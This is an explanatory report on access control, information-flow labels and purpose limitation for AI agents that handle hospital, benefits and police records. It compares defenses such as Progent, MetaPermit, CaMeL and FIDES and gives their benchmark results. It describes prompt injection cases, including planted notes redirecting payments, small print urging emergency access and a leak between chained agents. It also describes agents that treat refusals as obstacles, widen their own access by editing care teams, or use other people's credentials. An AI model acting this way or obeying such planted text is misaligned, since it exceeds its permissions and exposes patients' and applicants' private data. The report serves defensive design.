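Relationship-based access control follows links between people, such as "treats" or "supervises". A rule of this kind might be: *a nurse may read a patient's notes if she belongs to the patient's care team, and her membership ends seven days after the patient goes home.*

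### One request, three answers

A man spends a week on a medical ward with pneumonia, where a psychiatrist also sees him for depression. The day after he goes home, the nurse who looked after him asks her agent to prepare a follow-up call, and the agent requests his psychiatric notes.

| Model | What the software checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | Is she a ward nurse? | Yes |
| Attribute-based | Is she on shift, and is he on her ward now? | No |
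| Relationship-based | Is she still on his care team? | Yes, until next Tuesday |

The role rule allows access because it does not consider who the patient is. It would also allow access to the records of a man who went home ten years ago, or of the nurse's neighbor, who has only ever visited the eye clinic. Its advantage is simplicity, since an auditor can print and read the list of roles. A hospital can make roles narrower by creating one for each job on each ward, but with 12 jobs and 40 wards it would have 480 roles to maintain.

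The attribute rule denies the request because the patient's current ward no longer matches the nurse's. That field became blank when a clerk recorded the discharge. On Monday the same request would have succeeded. Ending access at discharge is sensible for most of the staff but awkward for the nurse who has to make the call. It also makes privacy depend on paperwork, because if nobody records the discharge until Friday, the whole ward keeps its access until then.

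Under the relationship rule, this nurse can open the patient's record, but a colleague on the same shift who never cared for him cannot. This rule is probably the closest to how staff would explain their access ("he's my patient"). But it only works if the care-team lists are up to date, and a nurse who fills in for a sick colleague may not be on them.

These answers depend on how a hospital sets up each model. An attribute rule that included patients who left within the past week would allow access, and a care-team rule would deny it if the team dissolved at discharge. A hospital can even store care-team membership as an attribute. In practice, the models differ in which facts the software checks, and the role rule uses the fewest.

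Permission to open the notes doesn't mean the agent needs them. A call about antibiotics requires only a phone number and a list of medicines, but none of these rules depends on the purpose of the request. They also apply to the agent and the nurse in the same way. The hospital could add a condition barring agents from opening psychiatric notes, provided the agent's token identifies it as an agent.

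### Limits within a permission

A database table usually has a row for each person or event and a field for each kind of fact. A row limit could restrict the agent to this one patient's rows, and a field limit could restrict it to his phone number, medicines and next appointment.

Field limits depend on staff recording information in the expected field. A rule that hides psychiatric notes won't hide a general nursing note that says a patient was tearful overnight and has stopped taking his antidepressant. Similarly, US health privacy law gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the chart, but not to the psychiatric diagnosis and prescriptions in the ordinary chart. A hospital that bans agents from "psychiatric notes" therefore has to specify which of these records it means.

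Permission to read should be separate from permission to write, which covers adding, changing and deleting. An agent that can only add a draft can do less damage than one that can overwrite a diagnosis. Write permission can also let an agent gain read access. Under the relationship rule, an agent that can edit care teams could add the nurse it works for to any patient's team and then open that patient's notes. Under the attribute rule, an agent could gain the same access by changing the patient's ward. It is safest for someone other than the agent to control the facts that the access rules rely on.

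Time limits can end a user's access when a shift, a hospital stay or a single task ends. Rate limits cap how many records a user can open in a given period. They mattered less when the users were all people. A nurse who opens a chart every minute opens 60 in an hour, whereas an agent might open that many in a few seconds.

A cap of 40 patients per shift would stop an agent from copying 10,000 charts, but it would not stop a nurse from looking up one former boyfriend. It also would not have stopped the police officer in Shively, whose alleged searches were all for the same two vehicles. The cap should count patients rather than requests, because an agent may need 200 requests to review one patient's complicated history but could also use 200 requests to open the charts of 200 different patients.

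### Breaking the glass

Suppose the same patient phones the ward on Wednesday night, confused, and says he has taken too many tablets but doesn't know which. The night nurse, who has never met him, needs to find out what he was taking while a colleague calls an ambulance. He isn't on her ward and she isn't on his care team, so she couldn't open his record under either of the narrower rules.

Hospitals use break-glass access, which lets a person override a refusal in an emergency, subject to later review. Typically the system warns the user that the record is restricted, prompts for a reason, opens the record for a limited time and alerts a reviewer.

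The review is essential, because without it staff could use break-glass access to open any chart unchecked. It is also a lot of work. If 600 nurses each break the glass once a month and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take 100 hours a month. When the ordinary rules are too strict, nurses who are only covering a shift will also break the glass, and a reviewer then has to find the one who was snooping among hundreds who weren't. Frequent break-glass use may therefore mean that the hospital should fix its ordinary rules.

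#### Should an agent ever do it?

The best argument for letting an agent open records that are normally closed to it is speed. An agent monitoring lab results overnight may be the first to notice that a patient is in danger, but it may lack access to the record that explains why.

Even so, an agent probably shouldn't use break-glass access on its own. The mechanism relies on people being reluctant to use it. A nurse knows that she may have to explain herself to a manager and could lose her job, a risk an agent doesn't face. Someone could also trick the agent by adding small print to a referral letter, saying that the patient is unconscious and that the agent should use emergency access. And an agent that treats refusals as obstacles, as OpenAI's did on the Medicare portal, could use break-glass access to get past nearly all of them and open hundreds of charts before anyone reviewed the first.

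The agent could instead tell the nurse what the system blocked, fill in the form and leave the decision to her. This takes a few seconds, and a hospital has staff on duty all night. Her approval should cover one patient and expire soon afterward.

If a few seconds is too long to wait, the hospital can write an ordinary rule in advance, such as one that lets an agent read the allergies and current medicines of anyone who arrives unconscious in the emergency department. The agent gets what it needs without having the power to declare an emergency. The case for giving an agent that power is weaker still in a benefits office, where a renewal can nearly always wait until morning.

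### Fixed rules or a model's judgment

Hospitals need break-glass access because nobody can write rules for every situation. Researchers who design controls for agents disagree about how to handle the situations that rules don't cover. Some want fixed rules enforced by software outside the language model, because such software won't grant an exception in response to persuasive text. Others say that fixed rules can't account for context and that a model should judge each request.

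*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the fixed-rule side. It compares every tool call, including its details, with a list of what the agent may do, and blocks anything that isn't on the list. A language model writes the list from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A separate logic-checking program then determines whether each revision permits anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add permissions need approval.

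For the follow-up call, the first list might let the agent open only the discharge checklist. The checklist includes reviewing the patient's medicines and booking a blood test, so the model proposes two more tools, and the nurse approves them. The model then restricts both tools to this patient's number, which needs no approval. If a scanned letter later contains an instruction to email the chart to an outside address, the model may follow it and propose adding the email tool. That would be a new permission, so the nurse can refuse it.

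The argument for using judgment rather than fixed rules is that the same action can be right or wrong depending on what the user requested. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While checking past transactions, the agent finds a planted note telling it to send the money to Eve. A fixed rule about the payment tool can't allow the payment to Bob and block the one to Eve unless someone has listed every legitimate payee.

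In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) object to yes-or-no access decisions altogether. They propose Agent Access Control, in which a reasoning engine bases its response on who is asking, why, in what setting and under which laws. It could redact, summarize or rephrase the information. In their example, a senior manager gets a detailed financial report, while a junior analyst making the same request gets an overview with the client names masked.

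On the ward, such an engine might prompt the nurse to ask the patient how he is sleeping, without showing her the psychiatrist's notes. She gets useful guidance and he keeps some privacy, but she may not know what the summary left out. If it omits a warning about self-harm, he could be worse off than if the system had refused her request and she had called the psychiatrist. The engine also has to read the notes to summarize them.

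The two sides disagree less than it seems, and largely over which component makes the final decision. Li and colleagues don't want the agent's own model to guard itself, because planted text could sway it. They want a separate engine that combines a language model with formal rules. Shi and colleagues also rely on a model, which they use to write their rules.

MetaPermit leaves the decision on each tool call to a short, fixed list of rules. A model first answers five multiple-choice questions: whether the user wants an action, whether the goal is clear, whether the action is risky, whether the tool serves the goal, and whether the request justifies the details of the call. The rules base the decision on these answers and deny anything they don't cover. In the refund example, the model marks Eve as an unjustified recipient, and the rules block the payment. The agent gets an explanation, tries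 again with Bob's account and succeeds.

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies attribute-based control to tool calls and can combine fixed rules, a model's assessment and human review. Its rules can also cover a sequence of actions, so a hospital could block outgoing email once an agent has opened psychiatric notes. A developer can connect an agent with about ten lines of code. But Luo and colleagues report no benchmark results, so it is unclear how many attacks AgentGuard stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. Agent Access Control is a proposal and has no test results either.

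#### What the tests found

Progent and MetaPermit were both tested against prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. Progent was also tested on Agent Security Bench, which has ten other simulated scenarios, and MetaPermit on AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with more open-ended shopping, coding and everyday tasks. None of these tests used real government or health records.

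| System and benchmark | Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Described as maintained |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Described as comparable |
| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3-235B | 26.5% → 0% | 62.4% → 50.1% |
| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.9% → 0.08% | 62.8% → 53.9% |
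| MetaPermit, AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Qwen3-8B | 9.0% → 1.5% | 45.6% → 31.9% |

The rows for the two systems aren't directly comparable because the tasks and models differ, but the security gain within each row is large. The 0.08 percent for MetaPermit represents six cases out of 7,545. It overstates the danger, because in all six the benchmark's checker had matched text in which the model was rejecting the attack.

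With MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit stopped about 28 attacks per 1,000 tasks, but the agent also completed about 89 fewer tasks per 1,000. Although an online shop might reasonably refuse that tradeoff, a hospital might accept it, because a person can finish a blocked task by hand but can't undo the leak of a psychiatric history.

Most of the loss came from the open-ended tasks. Completion fell from 61.0 to 14.8 percent on AgentDyn's everyday tasks with Qwen3-235B, but only from 72.0 to 69.4 percent on the AgentDojo tasks with MiniMax-M2.7. AgentDyn's everyday tasks include instructions from third parties that the agent may legitimately need to follow. Medical records contain many such instructions ("repeat blood test in two weeks"), so a hospital's losses could be closer to those on AgentDyn than to those on AgentDojo. Benefits renewals follow more predictable steps, so their completion rate might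 fall less.

The results also partly support the critics of fixed rules. CaMeL, an earlier defense, plans the agent's steps before the agent reads any untrusted data. With either of the two larger models, agents using CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks under attack.

For Progent's figures in the table, Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every new permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The attack rate was still low, so something other than the approval step stopped the attacks. When a person reviewed the permissions on AgentDojo, successful attacks fell to zero. Such review needn't take much time, because only 6 percent of the revisions added permissions.

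An outside analysis, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that planted text may loosen a policy during an update. An approver who reads each request can prevent this, but if a tired nurse approves everything, the protection depends on the model that writes the rules.

#### The same question, a different answer

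Ma and colleagues also compared MetaPermit with a model that saw the same information and answered "allow" or "deny". With Qwen3-235B, the agent completed 29 percent of a sample of tasks under MetaPermit and 13 percent under the model's direct judgment. With MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 46 and 42 percent. MetaPermit also let through slightly fewer attacks in both cases.

They then submitted each of 50 requests 20 times, unchanged. The direct judge gave the same answer every time for 16 of the requests, and MetaPermit did so for 21. Ma and colleagues correctly describe this as a 31 percent improvement in consistency, but MetaPermit still answered yes on some runs and no on others for 29 of the 50 requests. Its rules were fixed, so the variation came from the model's answers to the five questions, which were identical across all 20 runs for only 3 of the requests.

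An agent that is refused access to a record can ask again. If a system wrongly allows a certain request one time in ten, an agent that repeats it ten times has about a 65 percent chance of gaining access. The gateway should therefore store each refusal and apply it to repeats of the same request until something relevant has changed.

#### Honest users and harmless reading

These tests are a poor guide to database misuse because they assume an honest user whose agent comes across hostile text, which is the case MetaPermit is designed for. If the nurse asks for her former boyfriend's psychiatric notes, MetaPermit would probably let the agent open them because she asked for them, whereas the care-team rule would block the request.

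The other assumption is that reading does little harm. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools freely to gather information for its plans. That is reasonable for a calendar, but in a hospital or a police department, reading a record is often the harm. A test for those settings would need to count every record the agent opened without needing it.

For sensitive databases, fixed rules should set the outer limit on which people's records an agent can open, which fields it can see and for how long. The hospital already stores most of the facts needed to apply these rules. An AI model can narrow the access further, for instance by withholding psychiatric notes when a call is about antibiotics, but it shouldn't be able to widen it. These limits will sometimes block a request that any sensible person would allow, in which case the nurse can use the emergency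 "break-the-glass" override.

### The FBI's rules for criminal justice data

The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sets minimum security rules for agencies and contractors that handle data from the bureau's national systems. The 2024 edition is version 6.0, and version 6.1 followed in June 2026. For version 6.1, the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) lists mostly corrections and clarifications, and no changes to the access requirements described below. The Texas Department of Public Safety says version 6.1 also strengthened the rules on privileged accounts and session locking, but California's list doesn't include those changes.

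The policy bases access on both roles and attributes. An agency must specify its authorized users, their roles and their privileges, and record attributes such as a user's employer, whether the person is a sworn officer, and whether they may search N-DEx, the FBI's system for sharing case reports. Users may search the national index of criminal histories only for an authorized purpose, and must give a reason if an administrator asks. The access rules don't require a link between the officer and the case, so an agency that wants something like the care-team rule must add it.

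The FBI policy's access rules don't mention AI agents, and neither does California's list of changes, but the rules do cover agents in general terms. They require least privilege for "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)", and an agent that searches for an officer fits that description well. The policy's protections also apply regardless of how an agency builds its systems. A department therefore can't reasonably argue that its agent is exempt because nobody foresaw it.

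Other parts were plainly written for people. Account attributes include a surname and a telephone number. According to the California Department of Justice, version 6.1 defines a general user, for training purposes, as "a user, but not a process". So the officer has to learn the rules on proper use, but that training requirement has no equivalent for the agent, such as a test of how it responds to a refusal.

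The deadlines also suit people better than software. Account managers must hear within one day that a user has left or no longer needs access. An agency must disable an account within a week after it expires or goes unused for 90 days, and within 30 minutes of discovering that the account's user is a direct threat to the data. An agent that makes one search a second could make 1,800 searches in 30 minutes.

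Emergency accounts are the closest thing in these rules to break-glass access. They give someone a new login during a crisis, possibly without the normal approvals, whereas break-glass access opens a particular record to someone who already has a login. The system must remove an emergency account automatically within 72 hours. At one search a second, an agent could make almost 260,000 searches in that time, so a department that gave an agent such an account would also need to limit how fast it could search.

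An agent might also keep running after an officer's shift ends. Officers must log out when they finish work, and the system must end their sessions, but the policy's explanatory text exempts processes that a user has specifically set up to continue. If an officer gives an agent a long list of names and goes home, the agent's work might fall under that exemption. A department can prevent this by having the agent's access expire with the shift.

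Version 6.1 may take a while to change what departments do. Texas will use version 5.9.5 for its audits through March 31, 2027, according to Texas DPS's *CJIS Policy & Documents* (2024). But the policy already included least privilege before version 6.0, so a Texas department has no reason to wait before limiting what its agents can open.

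## What an agent may do with data it has read

Access control determines whether an agent may open a record, but not what the agent does with the contents afterward. Suppose a caseworker's agent is properly allowed to read the medical evidence in a disability file and to send email, which it needs to ask landlords to confirm rents. If it mentions a tenant's epilepsy in an email about the rent, it discloses the condition to the landlord without exceeding either permission.

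Information-flow control is the set of rules on where data may go after an agent has read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, compares access control to a gate because it can only allow or deny access. The office could take away the agent's email tool, but then the agent couldn't confirm any rents. The office needs a rule that lets the agent write to landlords but keeps the medical file out of the messages.

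### Instructions hidden in an application

The leak in that example was an accident, but someone can also cause one on purpose through prompt injection, as with the small print on the pay stub. Benefits applications often have a free-text box where people explain, for example, that a grandmother has moved in. The agent has to read the box to do its job, so an applicant could hide an instruction there to send another family's file somewhere.

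David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why language models are vulnerable to prompt injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training can make it better at ignoring stray instructions, but there may never be a complete fix. Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weak because an attacker can always reword the instruction.

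David C therefore recommends limits that don't depend on the model. One simple rule, from an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An applicant can't open other families' files, so the agent couldn't either while handling the application. The rule is safe but strict, because it would also stop the agent from comparing the application with the state's prison-match data, which applicants can't search.

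### Following data with labels

Labels offer a less drastic limit. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps, which would work like this for the disability file:

1. **Label the data.** The software marks everything the agent reads with who may see it and whether its source is trusted. The medical evidence might be open to the caseworker, her supervisor and a medical reviewer. The free-text box counts as untrusted, since an applicant can write anything there.
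2. **Pass the labels on.** Anything the agent produces inherits the strictest labels of its sources. If the caseworker, the supervisor and the landlord may read the rent letter, a summary of the letter and the medical evidence may go only to the caseworker and the supervisor, who are on both lists. If either source is untrusted, so is the summary.
3. **Check before acting.** Before each tool call, the gateway compares the labels with the destination. It refuses to email the summary to the landlord. It can also refuse to change a benefit if untrusted text may have influenced the request.

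The last check works even if the applicant's hidden sentence completely controls the model's output. The two kinds of label serve different purposes. A rule about who may read the data doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage, because a manipulated agent can send the data only to people already allowed to see it.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 implement this idea in working agents. Once a model reads untrusted text, everything it does afterward counts as untrusted too, so both systems keep such text away from the model that makes the decisions.

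CaMeL, a defense by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, uses two models (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). One receives only the caseworker's request and writes a short program, such as "read the application, find the rent, draft a letter to the landlord." The other reads the application but has no tools, so it can only supply values for the program to use. An instruction hidden in the application might change the rent figure, but it can't add a step that emails a file. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules before each tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents completed 77 percent of the simulated tasks in AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84 percent with no defense.

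Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the model plan one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES shows the model a placeholder instead. The model can pass the placeholder to another tool without seeing the text. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a narrow question about the text. If the second model can answer only yes or no, its answer can carry almost nothing of a hidden instruction back to the first model.

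In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. The placeholders alone reduced this to 21, and adding label checks reduced it to zero. Label checks also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent, but it then completed far fewer tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
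|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers some of the lost work in three of the four settings, but its banking score is still little more than half that of the unprotected agent. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the checks forbid. A benefits agent would have the same trouble with an employer's letter asking the office to correct a wage. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mishandled the placeholders. FIDES completed 41 percent of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68 percent with o1, a stronger model at the time, so current models would probably lose less work to such mistakes.

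### Gaps in the tracking

Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). With its policy checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5 percent of tasks, compared with about 70 percent with the checks off. Other designs also complete fewer tasks when their policies are on. Garby and colleagues note that the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

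They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. It updates a value's label when a step changes the value, but not when secret data causes the program to skip that step. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret while still labeled public. FIDES has a similar, acknowledged gap, since it tracks data that an agent copies but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If a hospital's agent books a certain kind of transport only for dialysis patients, the transport company learns a diagnosis from the booking alone.

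Garby and colleagues built their own agent on a programming language whose label tracking comes with a computer-checked proof. The agent rehearses its plan on simulated data before running it for real. The plan can also state in advance which untrusted data the agent will rely on. Across three models, the agent completed 65 to 75 percent of the banking tasks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Labels can't easily prevent such attacks, because the user asked the agent to trust the file. If a caseworker tells her agent to update a family's bank details from an uploaded form, someone still has to confirm that the family sent the form.

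Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. The first two agents handled an instruction planted in the database as data, and it did no harm. The coordinator then included it in a request to the third agent, which trusted the whole request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's rules on who may receive data, so a ban on outside addresses might have stopped the email.

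Researchers propose sending instructions and data between agents separately, to close a gap that remains when each agent uses CaMeL on its own. On their benchmark, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it on its own, and none when instructions and data were also sent separately. CaMeL alone accounted for most of the reduction, but an attacker who knows about the gap between agents will target it.

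In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, as an experimental feature. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats the tool's data as trusted and public. A health database needs the opposite default, because one forgotten label could let an agent send diagnoses anywhere. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter, but an agency can already refuse to connect any tool that lacks a label. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP tools, and it plans to work with the MCP community on a shared format.

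### What an agent remembers

Agents that save notes can carry one person's information into another person's case. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of a research lab that shares one AI assistant. A student asks it to remember that they will be away on Friday for a medical appointment. Another student later asks who is free on Friday, and the answer may draw on the first student's private information, even though nobody has attacked the system. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) describes a more serious version, in which a medical agent mentions one patient's diagnosis while discussing another patient.

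The cause can be as simple as keeping everyone's notes in one searchable store, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also describes. A benefits office can avoid most of this by giving each case its own store. If agents must share a store, each entry should name its owner. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose shared memory held several people's login details. The agents used the wrong person's details mainly when the user's own were missing and the memory contained a single set worded as if it were the user's.

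In 29 of those runs, the agent passed the benchmark's official check while using someone else's access token. A test that measures only whether the agent finished its task will miss this kind of error. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that many security tests can't detect leaks between cases because they clear the agent's memory after each task. An agency should therefore test several cases in a row without clearing the memory, and check whether facts from the first case appear in the answers to the last.

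A prompt injection can also persist in an agent's memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let an instruction planted in a document or website enter the app's saved memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. In a benefits office, one malicious benefits application could affect every later case, so untrusted text should never go into memory shared between cases.

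### What the model provider keeps

If the agent's model runs on another company's computers, that company receives every record the model reads. Label checks may not cover this transfer. Costa and colleagues treat requests to the model as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that an operator can add an earlier check. In practice, the agency relies mostly on its contract with the provider.

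The contract should specify whether the provider may train models on the records. Large providers' business terms generally prohibit this unless the customer agrees. Terms for personal accounts often allow the company to train on conversations unless the user opts out, so a caseworker who pastes a file into her own account may be sharing it on terms her office would not have accepted. Training is harder to undo than storage because a model can memorize pieces of its training data, and deleting the original file doesn't remove them from the model.

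The contract should also limit how long the provider keeps the records. Providers have commonly stored business customers' requests for about 30 days to look for abuse, and some offer approved customers an option to store nothing. That option is worth having even if an agency trusts the provider to delete on time, because a court can order the provider to keep records. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until September and did not apply to business customers whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing.

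An agency can avoid the outside copy by running a model on its own servers, but it then has to secure those servers itself.

### When labels spread too far

Labels accumulate as an agent works, which researchers call label creep. If the agent reads the files of 20 families in one session, whatever it writes next inherits all 20 labels, and none of the families may see it, even if it is a letter that gives only the office's opening hours. Starting a new session for each family helps a lot, but labels still accumulate within a single case that combines medical, wage and housing records.

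*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. Labels spread less when agents communicated directly than when they went through a coordinator, and less when only a few agents handled the sensitive tools. Adding agents also helped, but it can create many more connections to monitor. Ten agents that can all contact one another have 45 connections, and 20 agents have 190. No arrangement, even the ideal one, stopped the spread completely. The simulation didn't use a language model, so it doesn't show how well real agents would perform.

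Another approach is to work out which sources affected a result and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) did this on AgentDojo and removed half of the unnecessary labels, but it also dropped a necessary label in 3.9 percent of test episodes. At that rate, an office that handled 1,000 cases a day would lose a necessary label in about 39 of them. Some of those mistakes would do no harm, but any of them could disclose medical information.

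An agent still has to share some of the information it reads. A housing office may need to know that a tenant requires a ground-floor apartment, but not that she has multiple sclerosis. The sentence "needs a ground-floor apartment" comes from her medical file, so it has the same label as the diagnosis. Someone has to decide that the sentence is safe to send, a step called declassification.

A caseworker asked to approve every message would soon stop reading them closely, so a model could decide instead. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., 2026) describes software that intercepts everything an agent tries to write or share outside. When necessary, a separate model that can't see the agent's conversation compares the draft with the protected records. In one test, this cut leaks from 52.2 to 0.5 percent. The agent still completed 72.4 percent of ordinary tasks, compared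 with 75.9 percent under the best of the other defenses. But the final judgment still comes from a model, which could miss a diagnosis that the draft only hints at.

FIDES can limit the agent to short answers, but this is less useful for keeping sensitive data confidential. Although a yes or no can hardly carry a hidden instruction, it can still reveal whether a patient has HIV.

A fixed template is probably best for routine messages. The office decides once that a housing letter may contain a name, an address and one item from a short list of needs, and the software fills in the blanks. This lets someone who knows the law and has time to think make the decision. Unusual messages can go to the caseworker, with the exact text and the name of anyone who would be seeing the information for the first time.

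## Purpose limitation: what a record may be used for

Controls on where a record may go don't limit what the recipient does with it. Suppose a benefits office may send an applicant's address to a county investigator so he can confirm that the family lives in the county. The investigator also tracks down people with unpaid parking fines. If he uses the address for that, a label check wouldn't stop him, because the address hasn't gone to anyone new.

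Purpose limitation restricts the use of a record as well as access to it. It overlaps with consent, secrecy and least privilege but differs from each. Consent depends on the person's agreement, and an applicant who needs food has little real choice about giving her address. Secrecy concerns who knows a fact, but the office can misuse her address even though her landlord already knows it. Least privilege limits how much an agent can open, but an agent that can read only two fields can still use one of them for the wrong reason.

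### What the laws allow

The US Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies' records, lets people prevent an agency from using their records for a new purpose without their consent, according to *Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002). But the Act has about a dozen exceptions, some of them broad.

Under the Privacy Act, an agency may show a record to its own staff who need it for their duties. It may also disclose a record for a "routine use", defined as one compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency writes its own list of routine uses, publishes it in the Federal Register and accepts comments for 30 days. Courts can reject a use that isn't compatible. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled against naval investigators who had passed a man's criminal investigation file to his civilian employer, because the purpose of the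 disclosure had too little in common with the purpose of collecting the file. The Act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, so it does little for most other immigrants.

A 1988 amendment covers computer matching, in which agencies compare whole sets of records, for instance to find people who draw benefits while on a federal payroll. The agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose, legal authority and expected savings. Before an agency cuts someone's benefits because of a match, it generally has to verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it, the kind of check that Australia's Robodebt scheme lacked.

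It is less clear how the matching rules apply to an AI agent that looks up one family at a time. After a month, the agent may have compared as many records as a formal matching program, although nobody decided to start one.

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) lets hospitals and insurers use health records for treatment, payment and their own operations without asking the patient each time. For most purposes they must keep to the minimum necessary, so a billing office that needs the date of an X-ray shouldn't request the whole chart. That limit doesn't apply when one provider requests records from another to treat a patient. The exception makes sense because a doctor who sees an unexplained rash can't know in advance which old note will matter, but it also gives anyone who wants a full record a reason to label the request "treatment".

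European law relies more on a general test. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization must specify a purpose when it collects personal data and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. To judge compatibility, the organization considers how closely the purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Consent or a suitable law can authorize a use that fails this test.

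A separate 2016 EU directive governs police data. Police may reuse data from one investigation in another if a law authorizes it and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. Using the same data outside law enforcement, for example to screen housing applicants, requires its own legal authority.

### The FBI's list of uses

A single document can state some purposes precisely and others vaguely. The FBI's notice *Privacy Act of 1974; Systems of Records* (May 2026) revises the published terms of the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), a database that police across the United States search for wanted people, missing people and stolen property.

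The notice adds two routine uses. One lets the FBI tell a licensed gun dealer whether a firearm offered to the dealer for sale is stolen, and covers only NCIC's gun file. The other lets the FBI share records with a national clearinghouse for missing and unidentified people, and covers only the files on those two groups. Software could enforce either rule fairly easily, because each names the recipient, the reason and the file. A gun dealer's agent would need just one tool, which takes a serial number and returns "stolen" or "not stolen".

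The general purposes of the database are much wider. They include apprehending fugitives, protecting victims of domestic violence and "solving crimes", which could justify nearly any search a detective might want. The notice also expands one group of people whom the database may cover, which used to be limited to FBI investigations and now includes suspects, witnesses and victims in active investigations by any authorized agency. Nothing in the purpose of "solving crimes" would lead a police AI agent to treat a witness differently from a suspect. The EU directive requires police to distinguish between such groups as far as possible.

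An expiry date can partly limit the use of a record whose stated purpose is vague. Police may enter a "temporary want" for someone they suspect of a felony or a violent misdemeanor when they have no time to get a warrant. The entry expires automatically after 48 hours, by which time they should have a warrant.

### Storing the purpose with the data

A database can't enforce a rule that exists only in the Federal Register. Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed storing the permitted purposes with the data and running only queries that fit them. They called this a Hippocratic database, after the oath in which doctors promise to keep patients' secrets.

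"Hippocratic Databases" uses an online bookseller as its example. The program that charges customers can read names and credit card details but not book titles or shipping addresses. The purpose also determines how long the company keeps the data. It deletes the titles a customer bought after one month if it needed them only for the purchase, but keeps them for ten years if the customer wants recommendations. The paper offers a rough design and no test results.

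In Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, the purposes form a tree, with general purposes at the top and specific ones underneath. A small tree for a benefits office might look like this:

- Government work
  - Benefits administration
    - Eligibility check
    - Fraud review
  - Law enforcement
    - Finding missing people
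    - Immigration enforcement

Purposes are arranged in a tree, and each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows every purpose below it. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits every purpose above or below it, and a prohibition always overrides a permission.

Suppose the office allows an applicant's address to be used for "benefits administration" and prohibits its use for "immigration enforcement". A year later, a new manager adds "law enforcement" to the allowed list to help find missing children. The table shows the answer to each request before and after that change.

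| Stated purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | Yes | Yes |
| Finding missing people | No | Yes |
| Immigration enforcement | No | No |
| Law enforcement, with no further detail | No | No |

The office had never allowed immigration enforcement, so the prohibition makes a difference only when the manager adds a broad permission without thinking through every purpose it includes. The last row stops an immigration officer from getting the address by stating a less specific purpose, "law enforcement."

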